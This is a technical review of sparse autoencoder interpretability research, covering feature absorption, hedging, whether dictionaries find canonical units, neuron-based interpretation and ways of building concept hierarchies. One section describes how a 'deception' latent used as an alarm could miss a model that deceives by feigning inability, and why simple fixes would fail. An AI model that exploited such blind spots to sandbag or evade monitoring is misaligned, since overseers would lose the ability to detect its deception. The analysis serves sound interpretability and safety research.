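The researchers gave the model examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of a new word. Most experiments used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model. They recorded the activation vector at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that predicts from the vector whether the word starts with that letter. For each probe, they found the latent with the most similar encoder row, then compared how well the probe and the latent classified held-out words.

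No SAE matched the probes. In sparser SAEs (low L0), the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In less sparse SAEs (high L0), they missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 (counting from 0) seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. Another latent, 1085, fired on variants of the word "short". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

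Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. No other latent had a comparable effect. After the researchers removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The latent therefore affected spelling through the absorbed "starts with S" direction, not through the rest of the word's meaning.

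To count such cases, the researchers had to separate absorption from harmless splitting, such as one SAE's separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. They included a latent in a letter's detector if adding it raised the detector's F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the detector's latents. Such a word counted as absorbed if one latent outside the detector, with some similarity to the probe, affected the spelling much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

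Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely by letter, and was higher in wider dictionaries and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also reports worse absorption scores for wider Gemma Scope dictionaries, in a range from 16,000 to 1 million latents.

The rates can be high. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a rate of 0.49 on Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK, at an L0 of 40. The rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to preserve broad latents. Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries also use the Matryoshka design, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

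Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it writes the answer. Spelling is also an unusually tidy hierarchy. The experiment shows that absorption happens in real models, but it doesn't measure how often absorption affects concepts such as "dog" or "deception".

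### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Wide dictionaries absorb broad features, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that narrow ones distort features in a different way. When two features tend to occur together and the SAE has a latent for only one of them, that latent mixes in part of the other.

Suppose the dictionary has a single latent for the dogs in the earlier example, and one dog text in four is about a corgi. A latent that points along p reconstructs the other dog texts perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on each corgi text, which averages 0.25 per dog text. The best single direction is about 0.96p + 0.29c. Its error is 0.08 on other dog texts and 0.45 on corgi texts, so the average falls to 0.17. The "dog" latent now includes part of the corgi direction, so using it to make a model write about dogs would also push the model slightly towards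 corgis.

Here the reconstruction loss causes the distortion. A sparsity penalty does little to prevent it, because the mixed latent fires on the same texts as a pure one. If two features tend not to occur together, the SAE subtracts part of the missing feature from the latent instead of adding it.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity rule | Reconstruction loss |
| Narrow concept | Has its own latent | Has no latent |
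| Fault in the broad latent | Silent on the narrow concept | Direction contains some of the narrow concept |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued the training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. They then subtracted the movement expected by chance.

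On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below. It decreased in wider dictionaries but never reached zero. In a smaller test that added one latent, the new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for style-sheet links but also for other links. This would be expected if the broad "rel" latent had contained some of the narrower style-sheet concept.

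No dictionary width avoids both hedging and absorption. Even the largest dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so some hedging is likely in all of them. Widening a dictionary to reduce hedging creates more opportunities for absorption. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, because it requires small parts of the dictionary to work as narrow SAEs.

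### When one broad direction is cheaper

A strong sparsity penalty can favour removing the narrow latents. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this happens if k related concepts are active at once, as in a text that compares k breeds of dog. In their model, each breed contributes the shared dog direction plus its own direction with length α, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ.

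Using one latent per breed rebuilds the vector exactly and costs λk. Using only a dog latent costs λ plus the error from omitting every breed's own direction, which is α²k. The dog latent alone is therefore at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two breeds and 1.25 for five. There is no threshold for a single breed, because each option uses one latent but only the breed latent rebuilds the vector exactly. So if most texts about dogs mention one breed, narrow latents are the better choice whenever the dictionary has room for them. This fits the splitting that researchers observe.

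Zhang and colleagues also call the loss of the narrow latents "absorption", but they distinguish it from the absorption in the first-letter experiment. There, a narrow latent took over part of a broad one, whereas here the broad direction replaces the narrow ones.

In calculations on artificial data, the switch occurred within about 5% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. This mainly checks the algebra. Trained SAEs switched close to the threshold in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a broad latent alongside narrow ones.

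In SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, researchers measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched a parent concept than its children. In WordNet families not used to design the measure, this gap followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another, but they chose a different version of the measure for each layer. Adding a parent's direction to the model also had about the same effect on its output as adding a child's, so the experiment doesn't show that the SAE kept a separate direction for the parent.

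### Is absorption a failure of training?

The dog and corgi calculation implies that an SAE's loss rewards absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, December 2025) instead describes absorption as a state in which training can get stuck. The theory covers SAEs and related methods that keep few latents active but have no separate sparsity penalty in the loss.

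An SAE's possible settings can be grouped by which features activate which latents. Within one such pattern, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. Training can therefore settle at a partial minimum, where changing either part alone doesn't reduce the loss, even though a better solution exists under another pattern.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds equally to both features and rebuilds each as the average of the two, (1/2, 1/2). The second never fires. The squared error is 1/2 for each feature, 1 in total, whereas one latent per feature would reduce it to 0. Yet the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust each number, is zero, so training stays stuck there. This helps explain why researchers often restart latents that never fire.

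According to Tang and colleagues, absorption patterns can arise when concepts form a hierarchy, and these patterns can also be partial minima. For example, one latent might respond to a single breed and another to all the remaining breeds. Training that reached this arrangement could get stuck there.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If training only gets stuck in absorption, a better starting point or a restart might avoid it. If the absorbed dictionary has the lowest loss, better training will produce more absorption, so researchers have to change the loss or the SAE's design. The calculation for dogs and corgis supports the second view whenever the model adds a "dog" direction and a "corgi" direction together. The higher absorption rates in sparser SAEs also fit this view.

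The theory of partial minima doesn't directly cover models with separate "dog" and "corgi" features, because a corgi activates both. Its main results concern features so rare that inputs with two active features are negligible. The theory may still apply to groups of breeds that have no separate "dog" direction in the model.

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which ties some of an SAE's latents to directions that researchers already know. It improved feature recovery in their tests on artificial data and real networks. But someone using an SAE to discover unknown concepts doesn't know those directions in advance.

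### A deception detector with a blind spot

Suppose a developer finds a latent labelled "deception" and sets an alarm to go off whenever it fires. The dictionary also has a narrower latent for pretending to be unable to do a task. If the narrower latent has absorbed the deception direction, the "deception" latent doesn't fire when the model feigns inability, and so doesn't set off the alarm.

The overall accuracy can look good. If feigned inability makes up 5% of the deceptive examples in a test set and the latent catches everything else, it detects 95% of them. But because the misses all fall on one kind of deception, the latent would never detect a model that deceived only by feigning inability. If the misses were random, the chance of missing three deceptive acts in a row would be about one in 8,000.

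Lowering the alarm's threshold wouldn't help, because a fully absorbed latent has a strength of zero on these cases, just as it does on honest text. Suppressing the latent to make the model more honest would also fail on these cases. The developer wouldn't notice the gap from the latent's strongest snippets, because they leave out the cases where it should have fired but didn't.

The developer could look for other latents whose directions contain some of the deception direction and add them to the alarm. In the first-letter experiment, however, most absorbing latents had a cosine of only about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space, hundreds would have a cosine above 0.04 and a few would be near 0.08, so the weaker cases are hard to tell from chance. The search also requires a good estimate of the deception direction, which usually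 means training a probe on labelled examples of deception. The developer could then use the probe itself as the detector, and in the first-letter experiment the probes beat the latents in every SAE.

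## Is there one right set of basic units to build a hierarchy from?

Every hierarchy needs a bottom level, but an SAE's latents change with the size of its dictionary, so researchers who start from different dictionaries could build different trees for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a definitive bottom level would have to be unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They found that SAEs fall short on completeness and atomicity, and other work casts doubt on uniqueness. According to a theory from October 2026, much of this happens because dictionaries are too small or too sparse. Other researchers now argue for returning to neurons as the basic units.

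### Moving latents between dictionaries

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector as a sum with one term per active latent. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes using a method they call SAE stitching. They added the term for a latent from a larger dictionary to the sum from a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

The corgi text from the absorption example has the vector p + c ("dog" plus "corgi"). A small dictionary with only a dog latent rebuilds p, which leaves a squared error of 1. Adding a latent for c reduces the error to 0. Adding a second copy of the dog latent instead makes the sum 2p and raises the error to 2. A fall in error indicates that the added latent carries new information, and a rise indicates that the small dictionary already covers that information.

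Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger dictionary's latents by how closely each one's direction matched that of its nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. If the cosine similarity was below a threshold, they called the latent novel and added it to the smaller dictionary. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent and swapped it in for its matches. The threshold was 0.7 for their GPT-2 Small dictionaries and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They chose these thresholds after looking at which latents reduced the error.

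In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Adding these latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error rose by half as much.

So a small dictionary leaves some things out altogether, and a tree built from it would lack whole branches as well as fine detail. Another problem is that some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggests that the larger dictionary merged concepts as well as splitting them.

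### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain the merging. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity rule favours the second dictionary, although "blue square" is not a basic concept.

To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. An ordinary SAE takes activation vectors as its inputs. This one, which they call a meta-SAE, took the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE and learned to rebuild each as a sum of a few entries from a list of 2,304 "meta-latents". On average it used four per direction. For the latent that fires on mentions of Albert Einstein, the result, leaving out a constant vector, was approximately

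Einstein ≈ 0.31 × science + 0.30 × famous people + 0.25 × astronomy + 0.21 × German + 0.20 × electricity + 0.19 × "starts with E"

Texts about Einstein nearly always involve a famous German-born scientist, so combining the directions for all these concepts in a single latent reduces the number of active latents. Absorption happens for the same reason, but with one broad concept instead of several.

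The decompositions make sense to a reader more often than not. In a test on 1,000 randomly chosen latents, GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced them with their closest matches from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

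But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise, or something specific to Einstein that no combination of broader concepts captures. The experiment therefore shows that the latent contains simpler parts, but not that those parts make up all of it. And if science, fame and Germany are all parents of Einstein, the hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph, not a tree.

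### Do two training runs agree?

The easiest way to check whether an SAE finds a unique set of units is to train it twice from different random starting points. Leask and colleagues did this with their GPT-2 dictionaries and found that 94% of latents had a match in another dictionary of the same size, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose got a much lower figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Two runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs. The GPT-2 dictionaries used an L1 penalty, so this may explain part of the gap. The models and dictionary sizes also differ.

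If the model has many more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could both find real features and still show low agreement. Each could find a different subset, like two botanists who each collect a thousand species from the same forest. We would then expect the most common features to turn up in both runs.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues turned this idea into a theory. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of atomic directions, or atoms, with at most K active at once and none at negative strength. They also assume that the atoms differ enough that no two combinations of K atoms produce the same vector, and that every combination of K atoms occurs in some input, with strengths that vary freely.

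From these assumptions, they prove that the atoms are the only efficient way to describe the model exactly. No other dictionary can do so with fewer than K active latents per input, and any dictionary with fewer latents than there are atoms needs at least 2K active on some inputs.

This seems to contradict the coloured shapes example, where nine combined latents describe everything with one active latent instead of two. The two cases differ in whether the strengths vary. If "blue" is (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1) and both always occur at strength 1, a latent along (1, 1) rebuilds every blue square. But if an input is strongly blue and only weakly square, say (3, 1), the closest that latent can get is (2, 2), with a squared error of 2. The dictionary could add another latent for that ratio, but no finite number of latents covers every ratio. Whether "blue square" is a good unit therefore depends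 on how freely the strengths vary in the real model.

Real dictionaries are also too small to hold every atom, and they rebuild vectors only approximately. A second theorem covers this case, provided that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. If a dictionary of size m allows K active latents and its error is close to the best possible, it contains every atom with

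p_i ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, beginning with the most common.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Making the dictionary 32 times larger, from 4,096 latents to 131,072, raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

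### Parents and children in the theory

A hierarchy breaks the condition that each atom sometimes occurs without the other, because "corgi" never occurs without "dog". A third theorem instead assumes families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Under this assumption, a large enough dictionary has a latent that fires when the parent is present and one for each child.

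Absorption seems to rule this out, since a dictionary with p and p + c describes corgis more sparsely than one with p and c. But in that calculation both features had the same strength. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent. A text with "dog" at strength 1 and "corgi" at strength 2 has the vector p + 2c. Rebuilding it exactly from p and p + c would require a strength of −1 for the dog latent, but SAE strengths can't be negative. The absorbed dictionary therefore leaves an error of at least 0.5, while the faithful one can rebuild the vector exactly.

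But the faithful dictionary needs two active latents for this. If the sparsity rule allows only one, its lowest possible error is 1, using the corgi latent alone, and the absorbed dictionary does better again. The theorem assumes that the researcher has set the sparsity correctly.

Even then, the theorem determines only when latents fire, not their directions. The vector p + 2c is also 2 × p + 2 × (c − p/2), so a dictionary with the tilted corgi direction c − p/2 works equally well, and its latents fire on the same texts. Firing patterns would therefore be a more reliable way to link parents to children than the angles between directions.

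### Testing the predictions

The theory makes three predictions. Many latents of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both sets of texts. If a parent disappears as a dictionary grows, it should return alongside its children when the dictionary grows further.

Peng and colleagues tested these on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents using 90 million texts, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

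About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes. More common latents were more likely to persist. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller dictionaries, plus a long tail of narrow latents. By contrast, sorting the texts into more clusters only made the clusters smaller.

Dictionaries trained on different collections of texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The directions it found in different collections overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by about 1%, so similarity between the texts alone doesn't explain the dictionaries' overlap.

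They tested the third prediction on three hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of words, places and biological species. At every level, the best single latent classified held-out examples most accurately, on average, in the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. For some first letters, the parent disappeared and came back, as predicted. The table gives the share of inputs on which the "starts with a" latent fired in the Gemini dictionaries, grouped by the inputs' first two letters.

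| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the middle row with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. When the dictionary has room for only one latent per family, that latent is a blend dominated by the parent. With a little more room, each child gets its own latent, with some of the parent mixed in. For example, the 2,048-latent dictionary has a latent made of roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", which fires on 87% of the "ab" inputs and almost none of the others. The parent and children get separate, unmixed latents only when the dictionary has enough room.

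Dictionary size is not the only factor, though. The 2,048-latent dictionary had 32 active latents per input and the largest had 128. When the researchers gave smaller dictionaries the same sparsity setting as the largest, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

### Could both results be right?

Both groups of researchers agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they disagree about latents such as Einstein. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will yield a canonical set, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. Peng and colleagues would treat the Einstein latent as a molecule that should break up in a dictionary with enough latents and a looser sparsity rule.

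The GPT-2 dictionaries could well have been too sparse in this sense. Their size grew 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304 latents, but their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. A direct test would be to train large dictionaries on the same GPT-2 layer at several higher values of L0, and train a meta-SAE on each. If the atomic theory is right, narrow latents should contain less and less of the broad ones as L0 approaches the true K. If the Einstein latent still decomposes into science, fame and Germany at every setting, that would be evidence against the theory, at least for that model.

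The Gemini dictionaries already contain a hint of this kind. The median cosine similarity among closely related latents, such as those for two-letter prefixes beginning with "a", was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,000 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,000. We would expect this if the latents had stopped sharing a parent's direction.

Nobody knows K, so a supporter of the theory can blame any failure on the wrong sparsity setting, which makes the theory hard to refute. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal to choose the sparsity at which latents overlap least. But researchers who choose the setting that way can't count the low overlap as evidence for atoms.

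Persistence is also limited evidence that a latent is a basic unit. A latent that appears in every dictionary is dependable enough to put in a tree, but it could still be a molecule that all the dictionaries are too small to split. The number of shared latents depends on how closely their firing patterns must match. The largest dictionaries for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 latents, or 8%, when Peng and colleagues required a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 when they required 0.5. The findings may not carry over from embeddings of whole texts to the activation vectors inside a language model, where Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next.

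### A model may not consist of features

Both sides of this dispute assume that there is a set of basic units to find. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions this assumption by separating two claims. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that models represent some features as directions. The strong claim is that essentially everything a model does can be broken down into such features. Finding more directions supports the weak claim but provides little evidence for the strong one.

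The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" is a useful description of its play, but no part of the code contains such a rule. The tendency results from many other rules working together. A language model's caution, or its habit of flattering users, might arise in the same way. If so, a hierarchy of features would have no entry for it at any level, even though the tendency was real.

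A model could also use several levels at once. Suppose one part of the next layer responds to the whole Einstein direction and another part responds only to "German". Both directions matter to the computation, even though either the single Einstein latent or its parts would be enough to rebuild the vector. The basic units for describing activation vectors would then differ from those for describing what the model does with them, and better SAE training would not settle which to use.

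### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid one of these problems because they are part of the network itself, so two researchers who study the same model start from the same list. Bricken and colleagues gave up on neurons in 2023 because most seemed unreadable. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that giving up on them was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis.

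Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B examine neuron "poles", treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By Cammarata's estimate, about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% combine two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project at OpenAI that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but notes that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

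A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks in a layer. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text 95% of the time. When the second model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation restored 73% of the performance that could be recovered after removing the neuron.

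Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is fairly easy, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks. The simulation is a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

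In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### How a neuron's meaning grows

If neurons have offshoots, they may contain small hierarchies of their own. Cammarata calls the process recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

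However, the offshoots don't form a hierarchy of kinds. "Do it yourself" is not a kind of "iy", and the label for the first step is false of the text at the last. A reader can follow the chain but can't use its first step to summarise the rest. Readers may also see links that aren't real, since a few intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts. Watching a neuron during training is a better check on a proposed chain than looking at the neuron afterwards, because each step should appear in the predicted order.

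A different kind of hierarchy appears as a network grows. Cammarata retrained an improved version of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had many neurons for specific cars. Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, which would predict that a small network packs unrelated things together.

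Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay, describes a more extreme version. Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons remained readable but covered more, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This looks a lot like feature splitting. The number of neurons sets the resolution, as dictionary size does for an SAE, but the model's developer chooses it rather than the person studying the model. One could build a hierarchy by linking a small network's car neuron to a larger network's neurons for specific cars, but the two networks are trained separately, and the larger one may have no single neuron for "car".

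### The replies

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the Goodfire sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose, by factors of 1.4 to 6, in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts.

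The Goodfire figure also excludes a part of each layer that runs on every token. Including that part raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The critic has announced a further study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a second pseudonymous reply, asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. It proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, because people want interpretability mainly to understand unexpected behaviour. The request is fair because the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the dataset.

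However, an earlier paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reports that principal components give more complete and more understandable explanations of AlexNet, an image network, than neurons do.

Removing superposition would not make neurons the right units either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could have features at right angles to one another that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the network had room for all of them.

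### A bottom level made of neurons

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, a manageable number for the bottom of a hierarchy and far fewer than the tens of millions of latents in the largest dictionaries. But 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 in each of the model's 62 layers, compared with 50 or 100 active latents in a Qwen-Scope dictionary. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and an SAE also loses some accuracy. Still, a reader explaining one token would rely on the upper levels far more with neurons than with latents.

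Those upper levels would probably have to consist of groups of neurons, like the core set that the seven weekdays share in GPT-2. The neurons in such a group also take part in other patterns, so whoever builds the tree still has to decide which patterns to use as parents.

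## Can a hierarchy be read out of features that have already been learned?

Researchers have already trained and released large dictionaries for many models, so the easiest way to build a hierarchy is to arrange the latents of an existing dictionary. This requires a measure of which latents are related and a way to tell which latent in each pair is broader. Researchers have compared latents by their directions, their strengths, the tokens on which they fire and their text labels. Each of these comparisons can reveal real relations, but each can also miss them or link unrelated latents.

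### Comparing directions

The simplest measure is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, which requires the dictionary but no text. Leask and colleagues chose it partly because it takes less compute than comparing activations. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, the two measures mostly agreed for closely matched latents. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variation in the other.

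The cosine between two latents' directions can't show which latent is the parent, because it is the same whichever latent comes first. It can also miss the relation altogether. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even when the SAEs reconstruct every vector exactly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together.

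The faithful and absorbed dictionaries for dogs and corgis come close to these extremes. A method based on directions would find the relation only in the absorbed dictionary, and a method based on firing only in the faithful one.

### Masked cosine similarity

Bricken and colleagues compared latents by how strongly they fire on each token. For any two latents, we can list their strengths on every token and take the cosine between the two lists. A broad latent fires on many tokens where a narrow one doesn't, which lowers the cosine even if the narrow concept lies entirely within the broad one. Masked cosine similarity avoids this by using only the tokens where one chosen latent fires, in this case the narrow one.

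Suppose a dog latent fires on 1,000 tokens, a corgi latent on 100, and both on 95, always with a strength of 1.

| Tokens compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 95/√(1,000 × 100) = 0.30 |
| Tokens where the dog latent fires | 95/√(1,000 × 95) = 0.31 |
| Tokens where the corgi latent fires | 95/√(95 × 100) = 0.97 |

The original measure takes the larger of the two masked values, 0.97, so it detects the relation but not its direction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses a directed version, which is calculated only on the tokens where the proposed child fires. "Corgi" scores 0.97 as a child of "dog", while "dog" scores 0.31 as a child of "corgi". The paper also multiplies the score by the ratio of the child's strongest activation to the parent's, which is meant to give less weight to latents that fire only weakly. It links pairs that score above 0.6.

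The paper applies this to a series of separately trained SAEs, with 30 to 10,000 latents, for a small language model trained on children's stories. The procedure starts from a latent in one SAE, finds its children in the next larger SAE, then finds their children in the one after that. Some latents have several parents, so the result is often a directed acyclic graph. To make the graph easier to draw, the procedure keeps only the highest-scoring parent of each latent.

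Linking latents across SAEs of different sizes can recover relations that absorption hides within one SAE. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the general latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The general latent from the smaller SAE can therefore serve as the parent of the "Lily" latent. The paper offers the resulting trees as illustrations of possible absorption and warns against treating them as a map of the whole model.

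### Counting which latents fire together

Conditional co-activation can ignore strengths and simply count tokens. With the same numbers as before:

P(dog | corgi) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(corgi | dog) = 95/1,000 = 0.095

The "dog" feature is active on nearly all "corgi" tokens, but only a few "dog" tokens also activate "corgi", so the edge runs from "dog" (the parent) to "corgi" (the child). The activation coverage is the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. When all activation strengths are 1, the two masked cosines are the square roots of this share and of the share of the parent's activations on which the child is also active.

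Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, use a weighted version to arrange the latents of an image model:

C = (child's total strength where both fire) / (child's total strength wherever it fires)

Suppose the corgi latent has a strength of 1 on the 95 shared tokens. If its strength is 0.2 on the five tokens that the dog latent misses, C is 95/96 ≈ 0.99, but if its strength on them is 5, C falls to 95/120 ≈ 0.79. Strong examples of the child concept therefore count for more than doubtful ones. One latent becomes a parent of another if C reaches a chosen threshold.

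The result also depends on what researchers count. Cows often stand in fields, so counting whole images might make "field" a parent of "cow". Wittenmayer and colleagues count small patches of each image instead. With text, counting whole documents instead of tokens would create the same problem.

Even with patches, the method finds parts as well as kinds. For example, "turtle" can be a parent of both "leatherback turtle", which is a kind of turtle, and "turtle shell", which is a part of one. People who rated 990 of the parent-child pairs found most of them mostly or fully related, but their ratings don't distinguish kinds from parts.

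### From pairs to a graph

A threshold alone can leave a tangle of edges. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, combined Wittenmayer's weighted probabilities with several cleaning steps of their own. They also worked with image models, mostly using SAEs with 6,144 latents. For their main experiments, they recorded activations on 500,000 images and built the graph as follows:

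1. They discarded latents that fired on fewer than 20 images, because so few cases give unreliable probabilities.
2. They drew an edge from one latent to another wherever the weighted probability reached 0.9.
3. They kept a top-level latent only if it had at least five descendants, and removed every latent that no longer belonged to such a group.
4. They removed latents whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, or about 307 latents. Such latents often fire all the time and have no clear meaning.
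5. They applied a transitive reduction, which deletes an edge if a longer path already connects the same two latents. If "animal" leads to "dog" and "dog" leads to "corgi", the direct edge from "animal" to "corgi" is redundant.

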